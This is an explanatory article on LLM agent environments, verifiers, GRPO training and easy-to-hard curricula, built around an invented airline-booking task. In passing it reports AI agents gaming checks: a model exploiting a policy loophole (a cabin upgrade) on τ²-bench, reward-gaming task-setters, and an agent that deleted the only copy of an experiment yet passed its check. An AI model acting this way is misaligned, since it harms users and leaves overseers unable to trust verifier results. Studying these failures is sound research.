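# LLM agents and self-improvement loops: graded multi-step tasks, environments and the checking of success

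## What agents, environments and self-improvement loops are

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in repeated turns until a task ends. In each turn, it chooses a tool call or command and reads the result. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, manages the model's memory and controls the turns. Agents repair programs, search databases, fill in forms and answer customers. Such tasks can often be divided into steps, so a designer can lengthen them gradually, and a program can sometimes check the result. Researchers therefore try to improve agents by having them practise on steadily harder tasks. It is unclear how far such practice can improve agents, and how much of the gain actually comes from stronger models or from people.

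To practise a task, an agent needs an environment, which packages a starting state, an instruction, a set of permitted actions and a verifier so that the agent can attempt the same task repeatedly. The verifier determines whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a set of tests, a comparison of final states, another model or a person. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This means that the agent cannot see the environment's full state, each action may change that state, and the agent must choose its next action based on what it has seen and done so far.

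### A task in an airline's booking system

τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra, has become a common place to test and train agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, gave its airline version 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The task below is an invented one, put together from the same kinds of parts. A customer asks the agent to change one flight and then to cancel another.

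| Part of the environment | In the airline task |
|---|---|
| Starting database | It is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The customer holds an economy booking to Los Angeles for 20 May, and a basic economy booking to Boston made at 6 p.m. on 14 May. |
| Tools | Look up a customer; look up a reservation; search flights; change flights; cancel a reservation; make a booking. |
| Policy rules | No flight changes on basic economy tickets. No cancelling of basic economy tickets more than 24 hours after booking. No change to the database without the customer's consent. |
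| Instruction | Move the Los Angeles trip to the first flight on 21 May, pay any difference with the credit card on file, then cancel the Boston trip. |
| Verifier | The final database must match a target: new Los Angeles flight, difference charged to that card, Boston trip cancelled, everything else as before. |

A second language model plays the customer. It has the instruction, which the agent never sees, and conveys its contents in conversation. The agent has the policy rules and the tools, but sees only the parts of the database that its lookups return.

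A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the trajectory is the record of its steps. In a correct rollout, the agent looks up the customer and both reservations, works out that the Boston booking can still be cancelled because it is 21 hours old, searches the flights for 21 May, reads the plan back to the customer, gets consent and makes the two changes. These steps depend on one another, so if the agent records the wrong reservation number, it will later cancel the wrong trip. The number of dependent steps is the task's horizon. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts.

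The tools are ordinary Python functions that respond the same way every time, but the simulated customer's wording varies between rollouts. Yao and colleagues therefore compare databases and don't prescribe how the conversation should go. For that comparison to be fair, the instruction must lead to exactly one final database. The table mentions a credit card because the simulated customer might otherwise name a different means of payment in each rollout, and an agent that made no mistakes would end up with a database that doesn't match the target. Where the customer has asked for a fact, such as the amount of a refund, the verifier also checks that the agent's messages include it. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

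This kind of verifier can accept a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one. If the agent cancels the Boston trip without asking for consent, it breaks a rule, but the final database is still correct and the reward is 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of a shop agent that issues a return before the customer has confirmed it. The gap is wider for tasks where the agent should refuse the request. If the Boston booking were two days old and the customer wanted only to cancel it, the correct final database would be the same as the starting one, so an agent that did nothing would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the original airline tasks.

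A false negative is a successful attempt that the verifier rejects. Suppose the Los Angeles ticket is also basic economy, so the answer key requires the agent to refuse the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes such a case in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. The written policy let basic economy passengers change cabin and let passengers in other cabins change flights, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The verifier recorded a failure. Anthropic's announcement presents this route as legitimate, but its model card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes it as "loophole exploitation" and adds that more explicit policy wording removed the behaviour. Whether this was a false negative depends on what the airline meant by its rule, which the wording left unclear.

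*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) offers a rubric for sorting such cases. Two language models receive the transcript, policy text and answer key of a failed run. They should attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the task best explains the failure. The cabin upgrade would probably meet these conditions, since the rubric uses the policy as written rather than its intent.

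### How a rollout becomes training

The simplest method is fine-tuning on accepted trajectories. A developer runs an agent on many tasks, discards the trajectories that the verifier rejected, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the remaining ones more probable. The trajectories may come from a stronger model, which Li and colleagues describe as the traditional approach, or from the learner itself. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) began training for τ²-bench's shop tasks by fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own dialogues and used none from a stronger model.

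Reinforcement learning uses both. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in DeepSeekMath and later served at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The learner attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

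Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four rollouts of the airline task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text and tool calls of the successful rollout more probable and those of the others less so. One further term limits how much a single update can change any probability, and another penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO avoids this extra training by using the group average instead. *RePO* (2025) points out that when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage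 is zero and the task contributes nothing to learning.

Plain GRPO gives one advantage to the whole trajectory. If a rollout moves the Los Angeles flight correctly and then cancels the wrong trip, its reward is 0, and the update discourages both actions. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on the airline tasks, with four rollouts per task. The researchers tested their models on 50 tasks from τ²-bench, which they describe as separate from the training tasks, with four conversations per task. After plain GRPO training, the pass rate of a model with 30 billion parameters fell from 58.0% to 54.0%. With a variant that also assigns advantages turn by turn and uses carefully calibrated rewards for individual tool calls, it rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. The drop was eight conversations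 out of 200, too few to show that plain GRPO does harm. The rise was 23 conversations, which is harder to attribute to chance. The runs also differed in length as well as in method.

One of their tasks closely resembles the running example. A flattering customer wants two reservations cancelled and a third changed. Before training, the model took 56 turns and 27 minutes, and called the cancellation tool with the wrong reservation number. After training, it finished in 28 turns and under ten minutes, and got both required actions right. Smaller models may make more errors even after training. In *RTPO* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with plain GRPO on 30 airline tasks from τ³-bench, the next edition of the benchmark. On 20 held-out tasks, 50 of its 118 tool calls still returned errors.

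### The loop, and three things that look alike

Training becomes a loop when the outcome of one round shapes the next. The loop repeats five operations:

1. Obtain a task, with its starting database, instruction and verifier.
2. Attempt it, usually several times.
3. Check each attempt.
4. Update the model or the harness in the light of the verdicts.
5. Choose the next task, for instance a harder one if the pass rate is high.

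An update to the harness doesn't change the model's parameters. It might add a note to the airline agent's memory to read the booking time before promising a cancellation. An agent that gets an error message and corrects its call within the same rollout improves only that attempt, not how it handles the next customer.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey that sets out a roadmap for the field, supply a notation that helps to keep different loops apart. They write version k of an agent as

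A⁽ᵏ⁾ = (M⁽ᵏ⁾, H⁽ᵏ⁾; E⁽ᵏ⁾)

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment, including the stock of tasks and the order in which the agent meets them. One round of improvement is then

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

X is whatever the round changes, Φ is the feedback that guides the change, and I is the improver, which proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. When GRPO trains the airline agent, X is the model, Φ consists of the verdicts on its rollouts, and I is the training procedure.

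In teaching by a stronger model, X is the weaker model M, and the stronger model supplies the trajectories to imitate or the corrections used to update it. The student may improve a great deal, but some or all of the gain is ability the teacher already had, and progress will probably slow as the student nears the teacher's level.

In self-improvement, M or H changes based on the agent's own rollouts, while I stays the same. For example, the airline agent handles bookings better after ten thousand practice conversations, but the procedure that trains it has not changed.

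Recursive self-improvement requires the improver, I, to change and later rounds to run on the changed version. The airline system would have to rewrite, for example, its own rule for choosing tasks or its own training code, and then train its successor under the new rule or code. Liu and colleagues argue that a series of better and better agents doesn't prove this has happened, because a fixed improver can also produce one. Proving it requires comparing the old and new improvers from the same starting point with the same budget.

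Real experiments mix these types. The 30-billion-parameter model of Modecrua and colleagues had already been fine-tuned on the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, before it learned from its own airline rollouts, and a third model, DeepSeek-V3, played the customer. The researchers also tried eight versions of the training set-up, most of them new reward designs. In the survey's terms, they were part of the improver, and they made the changes to I. In *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains agents on airline, shop and banking tasks, the learner makes its own attempts, but a separate model, Kimi-K3, analyses the failures, builds new tasks and plays the customer, so outside help enters through E. A gain in such a set-up shows that the learner can benefit from well-chosen practice, but doesn't show whether it could have chosen that practice itself.

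### Ancestors in games and simulations

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network learned to predict the eventual winner and the moves that a look-ahead search favoured. The opponent was always about as strong as the learner, so the games became harder as the program improved, and the rules of Go determined who won. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The self-improvement was not recursive, because DeepMind's researchers had designed the search and the training rule, and neither changed during training.

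Later researchers tried to generate the environment as well. POET (2019) evolved obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers together with the controllers that crossed them. It kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tried controllers from one course on another. PAIRED (2020), which introduced the name "unsupervised environment design", trained a generator to build environments for a learner while a second agent attempted the same ones. The generator's reward was the gap between the second agent's score and the learner's. There is no gap when an environment is impossible, because both agents fail, or when both find it easy. Liu and colleagues write that this reward steers the generator towards environments that are challenging yet solvable.

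Office and software tasks lack much of what made these systems work. No opponent raises the difficulty of a flight change, so someone has to write each harder task, with a consistent database, an instruction that leads to one outcome and a target to compare against. The check on success is also weaker, because the rules of Go define winning, whereas a match between two databases is only a proxy for serving the customer properly under the airline's rules. Rollouts are slow. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in three days, while a single airline conversation can last many minutes. *Not Every User Says It All* also notes that the simulated customer cannot be made to repeat itself exactly, so two evaluations of the same agent give different scores.

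Careful human work has not closed these gaps. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction by hand, ran an agent on it, and reworded it until they were certain it was unambiguous. But Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton HAL, some answer keys have the agent cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, and some tasks request actions that are impossible because the dates have passed. Sierra included a broad set of corrections from outside users in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026.

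## Why graded multi-step tasks may suit self-improvement

An agent that almost always fails at a long task learns little from attempting it, but a short piece of the same task can give it a mix of successes and failures to learn from. The case for graded practice is that training on short pieces should make each step more reliable, which should bring longer tasks within reach, and those tasks should then supply the next round of training. This argument treats steps as independent and assumes that skill on the pieces adds up to skill on the whole, but neither assumption holds in general.

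### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability s, its steps succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability sⁿ. If s is 95%, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time.

Since GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, only mixed groups are useful. If each of eight rollouts succeeds with probability p, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

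1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The table applies this to an agent with 95% accuracy per step. Its last column assumes that every rollout runs to its full length.

| Steps in the task | Pass rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Steps of practice per such group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 81 |
| 20 | 36% | 97% | 165 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% | 850 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4.6% | 17,200 |

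The agent takes about 200 times as many steps to produce one useful group on the 100-step task as on the ten-step piece. Practising single steps produces a useful group in the fewest steps, even though two thirds of the single-step groups contain only successes. But an agent can't learn from single steps how to connect one step to the next, which turns out to be much of the difficulty.

Small gains per step have large effects on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to one half:

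H = ln(0.5) / ln(s)

This gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. If practice on short pieces raised step accuracy from 95% to 99%, the pass rate on the 100-step task would rise from 0.6% to 37%, and 97% of its groups would contain both passes and failures. The agent could then train on the full task.

Some theory supports this picture. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that can already do each single step. It proves that reinforcement learning on final outcomes teaches the network to chain these steps up to a critical length. Beyond that length, the gradient used to adjust the network is close to zero. *h1* (2025) proves that training on gradually longer tasks can need exponentially fewer samples than training at full length from the start.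 In its experiments, training on chained school-level maths problems raised accuracy on harder maths benchmarks by a factor of up to 2.06.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every rollout failed during training and the model's relative performance. This is hard to interpret because a weaker model fails more often on everything, so the correlation would probably appear even if the wasted groups did no harm. Uniform groups do cost money, though. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with fresh tasks only after their rollouts have finished and the developer has paid for them.

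### Whether steps fail independently

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that times people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that a simple model explains these data. In the model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute that a person would need for the task, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the probability of success, and every agent has a half-life. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% task length, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 of its 50% task length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which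 Ord judged to be within the noise. Ord suggested that the model fits because long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task, which is also the reasoning behind sⁿ.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

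S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and declines over the course of the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. If the decline is real, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, and worse on very short ones.

However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any change in hazard within a task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of the tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes about 63% of ten-step tasks. The same constant hazard on every task would predict 39% on 20-step tasks, but the agent completes 47%, because most of its successes come from the easy half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show that the hazard declines within a task, however precisely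 anyone measures the curve.

Zhao also directly tested whether the same steps are equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, was given a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when they opened a 96-step chain than when they were the whole task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, but they suggest that steps taken from a long task can be easier on their own than in their original place.

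Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total, so the models needed neither a plan nor outside knowledge. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracy was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models did better with long histories, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning evidently removes the effect of earlier errors but not the effect of length that Zhao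 found.

Errors also cluster in records of working agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this increase may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors close together whether or not one error leads to another.

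The assumption that one wrong step ruins the task is also false, because agents can recover. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents solved the task in 72% of runs after a first mistake, compared with 19% for terminal agents. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since failing tests and error messages reveal programming mistakes that the agent's own reasoning missed.

An experiment with chains of table operations shows how much the chance to retry can matter. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) built an environment that refuses a wrong call, reports the error and leaves the tables unchanged. The agent may make up to twice as many calls as the task has steps. A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on these workflows chose the right action 82% of the time in steps 5 to 16 when it started each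 step from a correct state. Multiplying that accuracy over the 12 steps would give a success rate under 10%, but the model completed 16 of 20 tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model, which chose the right action 56% of the time, completed none even though it could also retry.

Agents often recover poorly from their errors in more open-ended tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 96% of its trajectories on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and recovered from about 19% of erroneous steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably favour both recovery and completion, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of recovery alone.

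The argument for practising on pieces depends on pass rates falling with length, as they do in METR's data and in the controlled experiments, and not on steps being independent. But without independence, step accuracy in a short task can overstate or understate an agent's chances on a long one, so it isn't a reliable forecast. The formula for mixed groups also needs care, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all passed or all failed, where independent runs would have given about 60%. A designer therefore has to measure each task's pass rate with the actual learner rather than infer it from the number of steps.

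### What filtered fine-tuning can guarantee

Reinforcement learning isn't the only method for which the starting pass rate matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse repeated rounds of fine-tuning on accepted attempts, with n questions per round. Let V(t) be the model's pass rate after t rounds. With high probability,

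V(t+1) ≥ F(V(t)), where F(x) = 1 − γ − a / √(n(x − b/√n))

The constant γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average. The constant b allows for an unluckily low number of accepted answers, so n(x − b/√n) is a cautious estimate of how many examples the model will have for training. The constant a grows with the number of candidate models that the training could produce and with the confidence required of the guarantee. The last term is a penalty for having too few examples. Repeated improvement is possible because a better model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more training data and reduces the penalty in the next round.

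Some invented numbers show how the loop behaves. Let γ be 0.05, ignore b, and choose a and n so that

F(x) = 0.95 − 0.2/√x

From a starting pass rate of 0.30, the guaranteed level rises to 0.585, then 0.689, then 0.709, and levels off near 0.71. From 0.045, it drops to 0.007 in a single round because the model has too few accepted answers to learn from. From 0.80, it drops to 0.73 because the penalty outweighs the little that such a good model has left to gain. The guaranteed level rises only for starting pass rates between about 0.05 and 0.71. Using four times as many questions would halve the 0.2 and widen this interval to between about 0.01 and 0.84, but no number of questions could raise the ceiling above 0.95. The ten-step piece from the table above, with a pass rate of 60%, is inside both intervals, while the 100-step task, at 0.6%, is outside both.

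F gives a lower bound, so a model may improve even where the bound falls. Liu, Dong and colleagues also assume a verifier that makes no mistakes. They tested the theory on shortest-path problems in graphs and on mathematics, with no tools or environments, so the results don't directly concern agents. On school-level maths problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% over three rounds with 2,400 questions per round, but fell to 23.5% with 600. Models that started with very low or very high accuracy did not improve, as the theory suggests. A 1-billion-parameter model that began at 3.0% on the same problems ended at 2.7%, and a 32-billion-parameter model that began at 97.9% on an easier set ended at 96.7%.

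The same theory compares two ways of using a fixed budget, either moving from easy questions to hard ones round by round or drawing on an even mixture of all difficulties in every round. Easy-to-hard order has a better guarantee if the model starts at a suitable level, each round has enough questions, and neighbouring levels differ by a moderate and fairly predictable amount. The order hardly matters when levels are almost equally hard, and a model that has mastered one level still fails at the next when they are far apart.

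In the graph experiments, the ordered version began to do better at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. The mathematics results varied by topic. On sums with several additions and subtractions, a mostly staged order scored 17 percentage points higher than the even mixture, but on finding the nearest whole-number root, a fully staged order scored almost 7 points lower. A graded order is therefore another setting to tune, and a poor choice can make training worse.

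### Whether skill on the pieces becomes skill on the whole

Easy-to-hard practice has worked well in arithmetic. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (ICML 2025) describes a transformer that could add numbers of up to ten digits. It attempted slightly longer sums and was then trained on its own answers, which were filtered with simple methods such as length thresholds and majority voting. By repeating this process, the model reached 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off. The same approach worked for copying strings and solving mazes.

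Addition is an unusually favourable case because every extra digit uses the same rule of adding and carrying. When an airline task grows from one booking to two, the agent also has to keep the reservation numbers apart and notice that different rules apply to them, neither of which a single booking requires.

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, looked for this kind of transfer in a crafting game, where an agent combines materials into a target item. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. After training only on tasks of one to five steps, a model solved 93% of new tasks of that length in at least one of eight attempts. It solved 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps and none of the longer ones. When the researchers added 5% of the available six-to-eight-step tasks to the training data, success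 at that length rose to 52%. Adding the same share of the longest tasks raised success on them to 11%.

Nie and colleagues found a similar drop and traced part of its cause. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on four-step table workflows, completed all 20 new workflows with four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps, and none with 16. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of 20 with 16 steps. It had learned the actions but couldn't pick out the relevant table as more tables accumulated. Hiding the others also gave the model a hint about what to do next, so the result doesn't prove that the irrelevant tables were the whole problem. Still, it shows task designers that adding steps can make a task harder partly by giving the model more to read.

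Two other studies support this view. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on single skills only marginally improved performance on tasks that chain them, while training on the chained tasks improved performance on both those tasks and the single skills. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models reason less about each task when a prompt combines several. They cut their reasoning by about the same proportion for every task, which most hurts performance on tasks that need long reasoning.

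*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Reinforcement learning on this puzzle carried over to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with structures the model hadn't seen in training. The results may be compatible, because even a small Countdown puzzle is a complete task in which the model has to choose an order of operations and join the parts, whereas drills on single skills leave that out.

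On balance, these studies suggest that lengthening whole tasks gradually works better than drilling isolated steps. In Men and colleagues' experiment, however, the successful long examples came from a program that knew all the recipes. An agent learning only from its own rollouts has to complete some longer tasks before it can learn from them, so each increase in length must be small enough for it to succeed occasionally.

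### Feedback, checking and saved states

Agents have an advantage over models that answer a single question because their environments respond at every step. In principle, this feedback could provide a training signal even when every rollout in a group fails. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps, so a failed rollout with sound early steps can still rank above one that went wrong immediately.

Deciding which steps deserve credit is difficult. An error message shows that a call failed, but a call that cancels the wrong reservation produces no error. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and terminal runs. When they asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run, the best model found it in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. A good teacher model can provide more consistent guidance at each step, as Men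 and colleagues found, but the learner is then drawing on ability that the teacher already has.

Another reason for optimism is that some tasks are much easier to construct or check than to solve. To make a Countdown puzzle, a program can combine some numbers at random and use the result as the target. It can check an answer by evaluating one expression, while the player may have to search through many. Similarly, the designer of an airline-booking task can choose the final bookings before writing a request that leads to them. But an automatic check covers only what its designer thought to compare. A later section discusses the claim that checking agents' work has become harder than producing it.

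Designers can also save intermediate states. If they copy the database and the conversation after step 40 of a 50-step task, the model can start eight rollouts from that point and practise only the last ten steps. In Zhao's experiment, giving the model the correct 24th value and setting steps 25 to 48 as a new task brought its error rate back to that of a short chain. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states while an agent is working. It records matching copies of the agent's context and environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments.

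The method requires a person or program to confirm that the saved state is correct. An agent that always starts from correct states gets no practice at repairing its own mistakes. Outside a simulation, restoring a saved copy cannot undo a sent email or a payment. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still passed its task's check. If a reset undoes everything during training, the agent has little reason to learn which actions are permanent.

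Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, objects more generally to comparisons with AlphaGo Zero. The investment firm Amplify Partners quotes him as saying that self-play works for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but is "so much harder to use in real world domains". In Go, both players face the same board and rules, so a stronger opponent is always a fair test. When one model sets tasks for another, nothing ensures that the tasks are a fair test. If the task-setter is rewarded each time the solver fails, it will set impossible tasks. If it is rewarded for keeping the solver's success rate at 50%, it can flip a coin and ask which side landed up. By the formula for mixed groups, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts at the coin-flip task would contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would update the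 model on nearly all of them even though the task has nothing to teach it.

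## How a multi-step task is made harder in small steps

A task-setter that aims only for a certain pass rate may produce tasks no more useful than guessing coin flips. Designers usually avoid this by starting with a task that requires a useful skill and changing one feature, so that the new task requires everything the old one did and a little more. Li and colleagues call this difficulty-driven evolution and distinguish it from adding new kinds of environment.

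The table shows five possible changes to the airline task, in which a customer wants to move a Los Angeles flight and then cancel a Boston trip.

| What changes | The airline task after the change |
|---|---|
| More dependent steps | After cancelling the Boston trip, the customer also wants a return flight from Los Angeles that costs no more than the refund. |
| A later starting point | The agent takes over after the Los Angeles change, with only the Boston trip left to cancel. |
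| An unfamiliar setting | The same two requests reach a rail company, whose tools have other names and return fares in another format. |
| A rarer skill | The Boston booking is two days old, but the policy has an exception for insured customers, which few other tasks involve. |
| Hidden or ambiguous information | The customer calls the Boston trip "the one to see my sister" and mentions the credit card only if asked. |

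Starting later makes the task easier, so a designer begins with a late starting point and moves it back towards the beginning. The other four changes make the task harder, and most of them require more than a new instruction. To add the return flight, for example, the designer must make sure that exactly one suitable flight costs less than the refund and add that flight to the target database.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) gives each task a difficulty profile, a list of eight yes-or-no entries for properties that the designer built in, rather than judging difficulty only by trajectory length or a model's pass rate. *OmniaBench* (2026) also uses eight factors, including ambiguous requirements, information that emerges gradually, and conflicting constraints. A task can combine several of them. Two tasks that need the same skills can then differ in a single entry, which helps explain why an agent passes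 one and fails the other. But a profile records only what the designer put in, and the task may turn out harder or easier than intended.

### Moving the starting point

A designer can vary the difficulty of an existing task by replaying the first actions of a successful trajectory and letting the learner continue from there. *Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where agents use tools over several exchanges with a user. The learner made 16 attempts from the same handoff point, where the replay ended. The handoff moved earlier if at least 12 attempts succeeded and later if at most one did. For the final test, every model attempted complete tasks without help. The table gives average success rates in per cent for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

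| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 23.7 | 38.0 |
| GRPO from the beginning of every task | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Moving handoff, first placed at the beginning | 22.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Moving handoff, first placed near the end | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| The same, with handoffs allowed between single tool calls | 23.3 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Handoffs between tool calls, chosen at random | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
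| Handoffs between tool calls, chosen from past results | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Starting near the end helped, though only slightly for the two smaller models. Allowing finer steps alone gave the rule about 50% more handoff points to choose from, but scores fell slightly. The best method recorded results at each point and favoured points likely to produce both successes and failures. Choosing points at random did almost as well for the smallest model, so part of the benefit probably comes from practising from many different positions. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so score differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

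The method also saved computing time because the learner generated less of each trajectory. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, training with moving handoffs took about 21% less GPU time than plain GRPO. Success rose from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one.

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in two stages. In the first, they moved the starting point backwards along successful trajectories until the model could reliably complete most tasks from the beginning. In the second, the model chose its own opening actions, and the researchers gradually lengthened this opening so that the model also practised from states its own choices led to, outside the original trajectories.

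They also changed how credit is assigned. Each attempt has an opening part, which ends in some state e, and a continuation. The model makes several continuations from each such state, and V(e) is the share that succeed. The two parts receive separate advantages:

opening: V(e) − average V over all openings

continuation: its own reward − average reward of the other continuations from e

Suppose three of four openings change the Los Angeles flight correctly and reach the same state, from which three of four continuations succeed. The fourth opening changes the wrong booking, and all its continuations fail. V is then 0.75 after the correct change and 0 after the wrong one, and its average over the four openings is about 0.56. The correct change therefore has an advantage of +0.19 and the wrong one −0.56. Unlike plain GRPO, this training can reinforce a correct flight change even in a rollout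 that later cancels the wrong trip.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Du and colleagues reached 90.1% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and 80.2% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The figures for GRPO, taken from earlier papers, were 72.8% and 56.8%. Some of the gap may come from extra examples, because Du and colleagues' method assumes a successful trajectory for every training task, which plain GRPO doesn't need.

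### Chained problems and adjustable generators

Long tasks can also be built from short ones. *h1* took school-level maths problems and inserted the answer to each into the next. In one example, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the number of pages in a letter. A program can generate chains of any length and compute the final answer, so nobody has to label the steps.

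The 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of chains of two. It would have solved 68.5% of those chains if its errors were independent. More training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two to only 37.1%. Training on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five raised it to 58.5%, and raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on chains of five, with the same amount of compute, resulted in only 1.5% accuracy on them.

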